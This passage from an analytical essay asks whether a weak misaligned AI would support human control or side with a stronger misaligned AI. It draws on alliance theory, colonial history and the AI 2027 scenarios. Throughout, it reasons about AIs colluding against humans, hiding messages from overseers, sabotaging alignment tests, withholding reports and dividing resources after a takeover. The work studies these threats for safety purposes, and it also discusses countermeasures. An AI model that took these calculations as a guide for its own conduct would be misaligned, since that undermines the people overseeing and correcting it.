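The objection is stronger in Burma, Nigeria and Ceylon. In Burma, Britain recruited the Karen into its army and police and used them against Burman rebels, which gave Burmans a reason to resent them. In Nigeria, it drew regional boundaries that made three peoples dominant. In Ceylon, British planters brought in the workers whose descendants lost their citizenship in 1948. Britain did not create every difference among these peoples, but it often determined which ones would matter at independence.

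A minority could still be right to fear the ruler's departure. If the empire had made the minority's neighbours hostile, they might stay hostile after it left. C is in much the same position, since people built A and accidentally gave it its dangerous goal. People may be to blame for that, but this does not make A any safer for C.

But it does give C a reason to doubt its protectors. A ruler who benefits from a minority's fear has little reason to reduce it. Redwood Research suggests that developers vary training data so that misaligned AIs are less likely to share goals. This would also make those AIs less able to unite against people. C might be safer if A had been trained to share C's goal, but people would then face both together.

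### The Harkis and the danger of outliving a protector

The Harkis were Muslim Algerians who served as auxiliaries with the French army during Algeria's war of independence, which began in 1954. Some supported French rule, but many joined for the pay, for protection from the rebels, or because French officers pressured them. Their service therefore does not show that they preferred France to an independent Algeria.

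France and the rebels signed a ceasefire agreement in March 1962 that ruled out reprisals for acts committed during the war. France disarmed many of the Harkis, and in May its government ordered officers to stop bringing them to France without permission. After independence in July, Algerians killed large numbers of them. Estimates range from several thousand to more than 100,000. French troops still in the country mostly had orders not to intervene. Tens of thousands of Harkis and their relatives reached France, where the government put many of them in camps.

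The Harkis illustrate *d*, the payoff to a party that backs a protector and then loses it. Suppose a villager who serves France keeps 50 per cent of what he values if France stays and nothing if it leaves. If he stays out of the war, he keeps 40 per cent if France stays and 20 per cent if it leaves and the rebels take over. One villager's service won't decide the war, so he should serve only if he thinks France has more than a two-in-three chance of staying.

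That chance can fall after he has made his choice. A man who joined in 1957 might reasonably have expected France to stay, but in September 1959 President de Gaulle offered Algerians a vote on their future. He could leave his unit, but his neighbours would still know he had served. If C reported A to its engineers, A might similarly find the report in their records years later.

France's leaders gave up Algeria because they decided it was no longer worth keeping, although the rebels had not destroyed the French army. C would therefore have to judge whether people would remain willing, as well as able, to restrain A. For example, a developer might loosen its control over A because A was earning so much money.

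The French government could have evacuated many more Harkis. People could similarly protect C by storing copies of it and its archive where A was unlikely to find them. But France remained an independent country with territory where it could resettle the people it evacuated. If A took over everywhere, humans would have no territory to retreat to, and C could survive only where A could not reach it or did not care to look.

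## Joining the strongest AI instead

The Harkis suffered because they had served the side that gave up. C could avoid that danger by siding with A early, and A might even reward C for doing so. Scholars of international relations call it bandwagoning when a state sides with the strongest power, and balancing when it sides against that power. They disagree about whether weak states usually bandwagon or balance.

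### Power, threat and the weaker side

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defined balancing as allying with the weaker side and bandwagoning as joining the stronger one. Walt (1987), in *The origins of alliances*, defined both by threat rather than power alone. On his account, a state balances by allying against the state that threatens it most and bandwagons by allying with that state. How threatening a state is depends on its power, nearness, ability to attack and how aggressive it seems.

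The two definitions can classify the same act differently. Suppose the humans have a strength of 6 and A has 5. If C helps A, it is balancing in Waltz's sense, because the humans are the stronger side. The common-obstacle argument is then a prediction that AIs will balance against humanity. If A's strength grows to 8, C balances in Waltz's sense by helping the humans. In Walt's sense, C balances against whichever side it has more reason to fear, and an AI that expects retraining might fear the humans more even when A is stronger.

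Waltz claimed that secondary states, if free to choose, "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side threatens them and the weaker side appreciates them more. His condition was that the weaker side must be strong enough, once they join, to deter an attack. This reasoning favors C siding with the humans when A is somewhat stronger than they are, since the humans would then need C's help and might offer something in return. If A could beat the humans and C together, Waltz's condition would not be met.

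### How often balancing has failed

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon and Hitler. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth collected eight case studies from earlier periods and other regions, including the Assyrian Middle East, ancient India, China before its unification and the Mediterranean during Rome's rise. They conclude that this evidence contradicts much of the accepted view.

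In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) used the same cases to test whether states that threaten to dominate a system provoke enough resistance to stop them. They found that one state routinely achieved lasting dominance, and that where none did, balancing was seldom the main reason. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't be saved, though a weak version might be.

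Balancing can fail, as it did in China in the third century BCE. The state of Qin faced six rivals that might have stopped it together, but it kept them divided. According to the traditional history, a Qin minister had promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a few hundred metres) if he broke his alliance with the state of Qi. After the king did so, the minister said he had offered only six *li*. Qi later stayed on good terms with Qin and gave the other states no help. Qin conquered Qi last, in 221 BCE.

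Qi's inaction is an example of buck-passing, which means leaving others to resist a common threat. *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) argues that states are more likely to do this when they think defence has the advantage over attack, because they expect to have time to wait. When attack seems to have the advantage, states tend to follow their allies into war at once. C would therefore have less reason to wait if it expected A to take over quickly.

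These failures show that C could be right to prefer human control and still expect the coalition defending it to fall apart. They don't show that weak states preferred to join the stronger side, since many resisted separately or too late.

### When weak states join the threat

Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 and found balancing far more common than bandwagoning. According to *The origins of alliances*, bandwagoning becomes more likely when a state is much weaker than the one threatening it, when it has no available allies, or when a war is already under way. Having a powerful neighbour also makes it more likely, because nearness makes a state more threatening.

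C is clearly weak enough to meet the condition. A very weak state adds little to a coalition but can suffer badly for joining one. This seems to conflict with the earlier calculations, in which the systems furthest behind A had the most to gain from human control, but both can be true. The weakest AIs may most want the humans to win and also be the quickest to help A if they think their own choice won't affect the result. C might be an exception if it knew something valuable about A.

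For AI systems, access matters much more than physical distance. A would be a close neighbour if it managed the data centre where C runs or reviewed changes to C's code, because it could then punish C before anyone noticed. A would be a distant neighbour if the library kept C on a separate network. Developers can therefore make bandwagoning less attractive by limiting what their strongest systems can access.

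Humans are powerful allies, but they may not be available to C. West European governments could ask Washington for help without confessing to anything, while C would have to reveal its misalignment and risk being retrained. To C, an ally that destroys those who ask for its help is not much better than no ally. The payments and promises that Redwood Research and Forethought propose would do the most to make human help available to C.

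How the conflict is going also matters, because states often join a war once they can see who will win. Suppose the humans have a strength of 9, A has 8 and three small AIs have 1 each. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the strength already committed. The first small AI will join A once A's chance reaches 45 per cent, the second at 48 per cent and the third at 51 per cent. A starts with 47 per cent, so the first joins. This raises A's chance to 50 per cent, so the second joins, and then the third. If A had started with a strength of 7, its chance would have been 44 per cent and none of them would have joined. A small early success for A could therefore lead all the humans' weaker supporters to join it.

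Walt also assumes that a threatening state might leave other states alone if they appease it. A wants to run as many calculations as it can, so no amount of hardware would satisfy it. C might only gain some time by giving in.

### Joining for profit

In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller (1994) argues that Walt found so little bandwagoning because he looked only at states under threat. States balance to keep what they have, but usually bandwagon to get something they want. Schweller compares opportunistic states to jackals that follow a lion for the scraps. He thinks compatible goals matter more than power or threat in a state's choice of allies.

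The versions of C described earlier differ in this way. If C wants only to keep the existing archive online, it resembles a satisfied state and has little to gain from change. If it wants the largest archive possible, it resembles a jackal and might join A even if it doesn't fear A.

A might ask for very little in return. Schweller notes that a conquering state often lets a smaller one share the spoils just for staying out of the opposing coalition. If the humans can win only with C's help, C's silence is enough for A to win. C could stay silent by withholding a report, without attacking anyone, and people might never find out that it had one.

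A faces the commitment problem when it offers other AIs a reward for joining it, since nobody could make it share after its victory. Several partners in Schweller's cases did badly. Venice sided with France in return for territory in northern Italy, but in 1508 France joined Spain and Austria to divide up Venice's lands. Napoleon offered Russia new territory in 1807 and invaded it in 1812. Hitler made a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and attacked it two years later.

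Other partners did well. Bavaria gained land and a crown by allying with Napoleon, changed sides in 1813 when he was losing, and kept most of its gains. It could do this because there was another side to join. Schweller points out that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. If A cheated C after defeating the humans, C would have nobody left to join except perhaps B.

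A could instead reward a weaker AI in advance. This would work for an AI that wanted something it could enjoy at once, such as high scores for its tasks. It works badly for C, because A could later take back any servers it gave C.

### Betting on shared preferences

C would not need a promise if A wanted the same things. A weaker AI might therefore help a stronger one if it thinks the stronger one is more likely than the people in control to share its preferences. Two AI systems may come from nearly the same training, which could give them more in common than a small state could expect to have with a conqueror.

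Suppose A would give C everything it wants if their goals matched and nothing if they didn't. C should join A if the chance of a match is higher than the share of its aims that C could expect to achieve under human control. The earlier estimates of that share give the thresholds in the middle column below. The last column assumes that a takeover succeeds only half the time and that people shut C down if the takeover fails.

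| What C wants | Chance of a match needed if takeover is certain | If takeover succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the existing archive online | 81% | No chance is high enough |
| To keep its present goal | 45% | 90% |
| The largest archive possible | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The most ambitious version of C has so little to lose that it would join A with almost no evidence that their goals were alike. The other versions would need good reason to think A's goal was like their own.

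The fact that both are AIs gives C little reason to join A. C may not know how its own goal arose, let alone A's, and a system that has gone through many rounds of self-improvement might have little in common with the original, even in its design. C would then be as unable as the humans to tell what a more capable successor will want.

A shared origin is better evidence of shared goals if those goals came from the part of training that the two systems had in common. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, describes two similarly designed systems called Safer-1 and Safer-2. Safer-1 is misaligned, but Safer-2 is aligned because the developers changed the later training. If real goals also depend mostly on later training, C could learn little about A's goals from the fact that they started from the same model.

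C's best case is that A is the same model running on more hardware. A could then be much more capable than C but have identical goals. Even identical goals can conflict, though, if they refer to the system that has them. If each system wants its own copy to survive, they may still fight over a server. A goal such as preserving one particular archive doesn't have this problem.

A weaker AI could also make the bet safer by shaping the stronger AI's goals. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a misaligned system called Agent-4 does most of the design work on its successor, Agent-5. According to the scenario's notes, Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. C has had no part in training A, and an archive system is unlikely to get the chance to train A's successor.

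### The bargain in *AI 2027*

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the more hopeful one, a weaker misaligned AI makes a deal with a stronger AI. An American company, OpenBrain, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new series of safer systems. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, suspects that its model is misaligned but doesn't slow down. By mid-2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which the story presents as aligned, and DeepCent has the weaker DeepCent-2, which only pretends to be aligned.

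In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned, in a way it could deny if China found out. The notes suggest it might hide the message in its public writing. It wants to gather power, computing hardware and certain kinds of information forever, and it cares nothing for China. It asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for betraying China.

The two systems divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost whatever it likes on Earth, and would help replace China's government in return for a few more per cent. The story does not give the exact split, which could vary greatly with the measure of power. Earlier that year, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200 times and DeepCent's speeds it up 150 times. If power is measured by these speeds, the ratio formula with m = 1 would give the weaker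 side 43 per cent. But OpenBrain also has five times as much computing hardware. If power is measured by hardware, the weaker side would get 17 per cent with m = 1 and less than 1 per cent with m = 3.

Neither AI trusts the other, so together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold their agreement, whatever later orders or retraining it receives. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The governments think they are adopting these chips to enforce a peace treaty, although Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. Both sides replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important ones, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of each side's chips, a side that wanted to break the deal would first have to defeat the Consensus-1 systems on its own hardware.

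The bargain shows how a weaker AI might betray the people who control it even if it doesn't trust the AI it joins. But DeepCent-2 joins Safer-4 and the Americans whom Safer-4 serves, not a misaligned AI working against humanity. In one respect, then, it resembles a misaligned AI that accepts an offer from humans. Some humans stay in charge, and the Chinese government later falls in a coup that the AIs have planned for years.

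The darker ending is closer to C's choice. In it, Consensus-1 is a compromise between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, both misaligned. The AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, and the Chinese system still has a part in the world that follows. If C could make a deal like this, the fifth premise would fail, because C would have a better option than human control. Both endings are fiction, though, and depend on the assumption that the enforcer would work.

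*AI 2027* also makes its weaker AI unusually strong. DeepCent-2 is close behind its rival and has influence over a major power's army, factories and data centres, so the rival would lose a lot by fighting it. A later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has even closer rivals, with two American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. According to a reader in the discussion of that scenario, Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources of space and another to 50 per cent, which are far larger shares than C could demand.

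### Whether C could check the deal

In theory, two AIs could do without an enforcer by inspecting each other's code and cooperating only after each had confirmed that the other was built to cooperate. But an AI's goals lie somewhere in billions of numbers that people can't yet interpret reliably. A might learn to read C's goals and confirm that C was harmless long before C could do the same for A. A could also show C one version of itself and later run a different one.

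*AI 2027* includes a failed inspection of this kind. Safer-4 offers to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if it can examine the model. China refuses, then has older AIs run tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, because it had been running security in the data centres. Lie detectors don't help either, because each side would need an AI to build them. C would face the same difficulty if it used tools that A had made or could alter.

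Even if C helped to design a jointly built enforcer, A could hide a flaw that made it favour A, and C would have to find that flaw. Suppose A gets 90 per cent of everything if it deals honestly and 100 per cent if it hides a flaw successfully. If C finds the flaw, the deal collapses and A gets 70 per cent by fighting. A should cheat unless C has more than a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw. In the oversight experiments described earlier, the estimated chance of finding a hidden flaw in a stronger system's program was only about 10 per cent. At that rate, A would expect 97 per cent from cheating.

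C could make some checks without understanding how A thinks, such as counting chips or confirming that a machine was switched off. A gradual exchange would also limit C's losses if C could stop as soon as A fell behind schedule. However, it protects both sides only if both have something substantial to withhold. If C controls 1 per cent of the chips, A would have to hand the other 99 per cent to an enforcer for the sake of a partner it could probably defeat.

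C might do better to have someone more capable inspect the enforcer. B could do this if it was close enough to A in ability and had no secret deal of its own. Humans could also help, using their trusted AI systems, but C would have to ask them to inspect a plan for ending human control.

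## An order among AIs that leaves humans out

A deal with A would be worth little to C unless something enforced it. People enforce such rules now, but C has no reason to care who does. C needs a rule that keeps A away from its servers and a power strong enough to make A obey. If other AIs could supply both, C would have protection without the danger of retraining, and the fifth premise would be false.

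The AIs would have to take people's property and power without making their own property less secure, and they would have to include C among those they protected. Writers have argued at length about the first condition but said much less about the second.

### Why robbing humans might endanger weaker AIs

Robin Hanson doubts that AIs could rob humans and then live safely under law among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), he asks, as he did in a 1994 essay, why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. They might well win if they acted together, but blond people might be next, and nobody could say where the killing would end.

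Hanson gives several reasons why such attacks are rare. Organising one takes a lot of effort and resources, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Each success makes the next attack easier to organise, which gives everyone more to fear. Victims who live and work among the attackers will hear about the plan early, and may retaliate or suggest a different victim. He therefore expects robots to leave humans alone if they gain power gradually, stay closely involved with human society, and settle disputes with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

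Law can protect AIs from one another even if they aren't kind, because it can work as a standing promise by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever one group attacks another. An AI that wanted to break this promise would have to persuade those holding most of the power to change sides at the same time, and any AI it approached might report it. If it needed ten other AIs, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one did would be 65 per cent. If it needed only two, the chance would be 19 per cent. The law is therefore safer with many AIs of similar power than with a few very strong ones. Like Hobbes's sovereign, it fails if one AI is stronger than all the others combined.

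Weaker AIs should be the most worried about a second attack. Suppose the AIs plan to divide everything humans own, and each expects its holdings to grow by a fifth. An AI that cares only about its average outcome should refuse if it thinks the chance of losing everything in a later round is more than one in six. A can ignore that risk if nobody is able to rob it, but C has to take it into account.

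The most developed version of this argument comes from Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he describes secure property as a focal point, an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to. His main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property outside federal ownership. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards and the economy would collapse.

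AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave humans alone, even after people stopped doing useful work. This argument differs from Salib and Goldstein's plan for AI rights, which relies on AIs wanting to trade with people. Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that human wealth will be safe only if AIs have an interest in keeping existing laws.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview by Daniel Filan, Assadi applies the idea to AIs of different ability. He expects the weakest of them to see humans losing everything and conclude that they could be next. Filan objects that the stronger AIs might rob only those who do no useful work, and spare the weaker AIs that still do some. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs will one day be useless too, and will still own what they have saved. C should therefore oppose a rule that lets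 others rob the useless, even while the library still needs C.

Assadi's historical evidence is mixed. He cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property after 1917, when industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war. The Bolsheviks also took property from nearly everyone, so the episode is better evidence against abolishing property than against taking it from one group.

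The Cherokees are a harder case for him. They had done much of what Hanson recommends, adopting modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one, but the United States still took their land in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American promises. But that loss of trust came later and did not save the Cherokees. C could lose its servers in the same way if A misjudged the consequences or didn't mind them.

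Even if the argument succeeds, it supports letting humans keep their property rather than their control over AIs. In the future that Assadi describes, people own land and shares but not AIs, and they could not retrain an AI whenever they liked. C might want humans to keep their property, as a sign that its own was safe, and still want them to lose their power over C.

### Why the first victims might also be the last

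In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could easily respect one another's property and not ours. If you saw a farmer taking eggs from a hen, you wouldn't decide he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Two AIs could likewise agree to leave each other's things alone without pretending that humans, who could hardly resist them, owned most of the earth.

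Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would end, but one can be fairly sure the humans would end up with the power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same to happen to laws that leave humans in charge of property among much more capable AIs.

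Assadi answers that people don't trade with animals mainly because they can't communicate with them. He credits the point to Katja Grace, who suggests that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if we could explain the job and the pay. AIs, unlike ants, will be able to talk to people. A man selling ice cream on a beach understands little of how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't seize his stock. But both are subject to a state stronger than either, so we can't infer from the example what Amazon would do without one.

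Slave societies are better evidence that law can exclude a whole group. For generations, free Americans in the South had courts, contracts and secure title to land, while the law treated millions of people as property. Property law also helped protect slavery. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the Supreme Court used the constitutional protection of property to strike down a ban on slavery in federal territories. Poor white farmers had little reason to fear being enslaved next, because who could be enslaved depended on race rather than wealth or strength.

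Free Black Americans had much more to fear. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a person claimed as a runaway could not testify or have a jury. The official who decided the case received $10 if he ruled for the claimant and $5 if he did not. People who could be claimed as slaves were therefore in danger even if they were legally free.

A weak party may also be safe after the first round because the strong don't trust one another. Suppose the humans are gone, and A has a strength of 5, B has 4 and C has 2. Suppose also that the stronger side always wins, strengths stay the same, and everyone looks ahead. A and B could rob C, but B would then be alone with a stronger A, so B refuses. C won't help A or B rob the other for the same reason. All three keep what they have, so the humans are the only victims.

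This peace ends if A's strength rises above 6, because A can then defeat B and C together. If A had a strength of 7 and the humans had 3, C would need the humans again, since B, C and the humans would have a combined strength of 9. So whether one robbery leads to another depends more on whether those who remain can still restrain A than on the example the first one sets.

### Where the line would fall

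In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that including several AIs like Sable, the fictional AI in their book, would have required distracting details about factions and their politics. They think it makes little difference whether one AI or a group takes power from humanity. Their discussion is about smarter-than-human AIs of comparable ability, so it doesn't really cover C. Even if the difference matters little to people, it may determine whether C keeps its archive.

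Some of their reasons for excluding humans also apply to C. They expect AIs to check one another's minds and designs before making agreements, and think it extremely unlikely that humans could spot a design that would cheat them. C, which manages an archive, would also have difficulty spotting one, and may be worse at it than a team of human engineers with good tools.

Assadi considers three rules that could replace the present system of property, and C would fare very differently under each. Under the first, a single superintelligence owns everything, so C is in the same position as the humans. Assadi thinks this could happen if an AI improved its own software so quickly that it left all others behind. He puts the chance of that at only 5 to 10 per cent, partly because the AI would have to use the chips it already had and produce all its own data. He accepts that property rights would not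 protect anyone if it did happen.

The second rule gives property only to AIs with superhuman skill at cooperating, so C would probably not qualify. Assadi doubts that these AIs could cooperate perfectly, since they might hide their true strength or break their promises. He also shares the worry that a weaker party might miss a back door in an AI built to enforce a treaty.

The third rule protects all AIs because they are AIs, and it is the only one of the three that clearly includes C. Assadi sees no reason why the world should divide into AIs and humans unless people enslave AIs. He points out that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people in general. If he is right, denying rights to every AI makes the line between AIs and humans more obvious, and so makes an order without humans more attractive to C.

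But C would have little influence over which rule the AIs chose. A would lose some hardware by choosing the third rule over the second, and would want something in return. Assadi suggests in the interview that weaker AIs could refuse to work if the strong began to rob others. Filan replies that the strong could take the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run copies of themselves, an option human conquerors don't have.

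Assadi answers that some jobs may always suit small, cheap systems, so the stronger AIs would have to replace any they got rid of. Assadi adds that the weaker AIs might threaten to destroy their own computers before anyone could seize them. C could not easily make that threat, because its servers hold the archive it wants to preserve.

### Who takes part in the negotiations

Humans might also lose out because strong AIs would talk with each other far more than with humans. Suppose two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. They hate each other more than they hate the tribe, so its leader secretly offers to help one of them trap the other. But the two nations meet every day about borders, trade and prisoners, and see the leader only now and then. The rival learns of the offer from hints dropped in these meetings and makes a better one to the nation the leader approached.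 The two nations then divide the tribe's land.

This can happen even if neither nation is loyal to the other. Each meeting gives those present another chance to defend their interests, usually in ways that harm someone absent. Suppose a party loses 1 per cent of its remaining share at every meeting it misses. After missing 100 meetings it has 37 per cent of its original share, and after missing 500 it has less than 1 per cent. If it attended half of the 500 meetings and lost nothing at those, it would still keep only 8 per cent.

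C has some advantages over humans in such talks. It can read a long proposal in seconds and reply at once, and it can exchange data in formats that people find hard to follow. C would be included if humans were kept out only because they communicate slowly.

Understanding matters as much as speed, though. A and B might hide messages in ordinary text that only a system of their ability could detect. C would miss these just as people would, because it could read all the text and still not know which parts mattered. A and B might also agree without talking, if each could predict the other well enough to know what it would accept. C could not predict A this well, though A could perhaps predict C.

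C also needs access to the negotiations. It runs on a library's servers, while A works with its developer's engineers all day. If A and B can communicate but C is on a separate network, C may have less access than the engineers do. Developers can make bargaining harder for all three by giving each system only the information it needs for one task and erasing its memory afterwards. But AIs that work on long projects need some memory, and A is more likely than C to do such work.

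The communication argument therefore implies that the systems with the best access and understanding will agree at the expense of everyone else, not that AIs would unite against humans. C could easily be among the losers. It might still get a place if B needed its support against A, but that would be because of C's strength, not how fast it can communicate.

### How much weight a weak AI would get

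AIs that could not rely on promises might build a new AI to govern them. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to a merger between companies. Companies that merge no longer have to bargain with each other or enforce contracts, but their managers may not do what the owners want. AIs could avoid both problems by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would have to check it only once, while building it. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a single AI in this way.

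The weights would probably reflect each AI's strength. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *values handshakes*, gives the example of one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can create a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This avoids the war, lets each resource go to the product it suits better, and leaves no division for a third party to exploit.

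C's weight would be much smaller, perhaps one in a thousand if A were ten times as capable and superiority were decisive.

A goal can also have some weight in Dai's average and still get none of the resources. Suppose A's goal has a weight of 0.999 and C's has 0.001, and there are a million servers, each of which advances the goal it serves by a millionth. A server then always adds 999 times as much to the average when it serves A's goal, so the successor gives C none. Even if the weights were 0.6 and 0.4, C would get nothing, and the successor would have kept the agreement exactly. Alexander's example avoids this because the parties agree on a mix of products.

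The result is very different if C wants little. Suppose C achieves 90 per cent of its aims with 100 servers, 99 per cent with 200, and so on. Its first few servers add more to the average than they would if they served A's goal, so the successor does best by giving C about 136 servers. C then achieves roughly 96 per cent of its aims, even though its weight is only one in a thousand.

For a modest AI, this is the most serious challenge to the fifth premise. On the earlier figures, the version of C that only wanted its existing archive online could expect to achieve about 81 per cent of its aims under human control. It should prefer the joint successor if it thinks there is more than about an 85 per cent chance that A will include it and that the successor will be honest. The version that wanted to keep its present goal could expect only 45 per cent under human control, so a chance of about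 47 per cent would be enough for it to prefer the successor.

A might agree, because 136 servers are only about 0.014 per cent of the total. If C could destroy more than that in a fight, A would lose less by including C than by fighting it. But if C could do no damage, A would have no reason to give it even this much.

A successor whose weights never changed could also protect C's share even if newer systems left C far behind, which people can't easily do. A would know this too, and if it expected to grow stronger, it would demand weights that reflected its future strength or wait before agreeing to any. As Mohseni observed about law, something has to enforce the arrangement once the weaker side has lost its leverage. Here the successor would have to enforce it, so C would need to be right about the successor the first time.

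### A coalition around humans

Training might produce many AIs that, unlike A, B and C, share some human aims but also have unwanted goals of their own. These partly aligned AIs might form a coalition around humans, because they would have human aims in common. The fully misaligned AIs might then form a coalition against them.

Suppose two partly aligned AIs, D and E, each give 60 per cent of their concern to human aims and 40 per cent to a private goal that nobody else shares. If humans control all the resources and spend them on human aims, D achieves 60 per cent of what it wants. If E controls them and spends 60 per cent on human aims, D achieves only 36 per cent. The same is true for E if D is in control, so each would rather have humans in charge than the other AI. They could do better by merging into a single successor, but they would need to trust it, whereas human institutions already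 exist.

The history of colonisation gives this view some support. European powers raced and fought one another for territory rather than simply uniting against the peoples they met, and native nations took sides, with very different results. For much of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy kept a good deal of its independence by balancing between Britain and France. Its position weakened after France gave up Canada in 1763, because Britain no longer had to compete for its friendship.

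C gives no weight to human aims, so it would not be a natural member of the coalition. It could still join against a common enemy, as the Soviet Union joined Britain and the United States against Germany. That alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat, and C could likewise face retraining once the coalition had defeated A.

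## When no AI knows whether it will be the strongest

C knows that it is much weaker than A, but other AI systems may be less sure how they rank. A leads today, but B's developer might release a better model next month, and A's developer is probably already working on its replacement. If A could soon be one of the weaker systems, it might share C's reason for wanting human control to last.

Philosophers and economists have long asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know how well they would do under them. They call this choosing behind a veil, but disagree about what the veil should hide.

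### What the veil hides

The best-known version is the veil of ignorance, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As Harsanyi (1975) explains in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, people who care only about themselves and their descendants must agree on the principles that will govern their society without knowing their social position, wealth or talents. This prevents anyone from tilting the principles in their own favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they also don't know their own idea of a good life, but they do know general facts about subjects such as psychology and economics.

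Rawls thought that these people would follow the maximin principle, judging each arrangement by the worst that could happen to them under it. Harsanyi, an economist who had used a similar device in the 1950s, considered this irrational. Suppose you live in New York and can choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you would refuse it, however unlikely a crash is.

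Harsanyi instead had each person assume an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place and choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his conclusion that a rational person would then rank societies by the average utility of their members.

Neither version describes AI systems very well. A knows that it wants to run calculations, while Rawls's parties don't know what they want from life. Both veils are also aids to moral reasoning, in which people set aside things they actually know. A misaligned AI that knows it is the strongest has no selfish reason to imagine otherwise.

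James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's version requires much less. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the people choosing the rules know who they are and what they want. They are uncertain only about which side they will be on in the many decisions the rules will govern. They are like players who agree on the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. None can tell which rule will help them in a particular round, so they all do best to choose rules that suit the average player.

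The economics site Econlib illustrates this with the rules on who pays for accidents. Even if you know a great deal about yourself, you don't know whether you will cause the next accident or be its victim, so you have a selfish reason to want rules that are fair to both. Liberty Fund (2013) describes Buchanan's account as less stylised than Rawls's because it relies on people's uncertainty about the future rather than on a formal veil. An AI that couldn't predict its future rank would be behind this kind of "veil of uncertainty".

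Buchanan and Tullock also explain how such people would decide how many must approve a decision. If only a few need to agree, they can easily harm the others, but if nearly everyone must agree, bargaining takes a lot of time and effort. People would choose the rule that minimizes the total of this harm and bargaining effort, and would demand something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property. AIs behind the veil would similarly want taking a system's hardware to be very difficult, since any of them might be the victim.

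### Four AIs with equal chances

Suppose that if human control ended, four AIs would compete for all resources, with equal chances of winning and nothing left for the losers. While human control lasts, humans enforce a division in which each AI keeps a tenth of all resources and humans keep the other six-tenths.

A risk-neutral AI prefers the contest, because a one-in-four chance of everything is worth 0.25 to it and the human order is worth only 0.1. Now suppose an AI values its resources at the square root of its share, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much to it as the whole. The contest is still worth 0.25 to this more cautious AI, but the human order is worth √0.1, or about 0.32, so it wants human control to last. It would prefer any secure share above one-sixteenth to the contest.

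The risk-neutral AIs would be much harder to satisfy because each would want at least a quarter of all resources, which would leave nothing for humans. They would prefer human control only if they expected the fighting to destroy more than 60 per cent of all resources, the share humans would keep in this example. The cautious AIs would also need some protection from humans, because they would prefer the contest if each had more than about a 21 per cent chance of losing everything through retraining.

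An AI following Rawls's maximin principle would choose human control even if its secure share were one-thousandth, because it could lose everything in the contest. A 99 per cent chance of winning wouldn't change its choice. But if it could also lose everything through retraining, the worst outcome would be the same either way, and the principle would give it no reason to prefer human control.

The result changes if the AIs know their ranks in advance. Whatever their attitude to risk, the strongest then prefers the contest, which it is certain to win, and the other three prefer human control because they are certain to lose. If none of them knows its rank, all four support human control if they are cautious, and none do if they are risk-neutral. Uncertainty therefore adds one supporter when the AIs are cautious and removes three when they are risk-neutral.

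Few real AIs would be completely certain or have exactly equal chances. The table shows which outcome an AI in this example prefers at different chances of winning.

| Chance of winning the contest | Risk-neutral AI | AI with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Human control | Human control |
| 5% | Human control | Human control |
| 25% | Contest | Human control |
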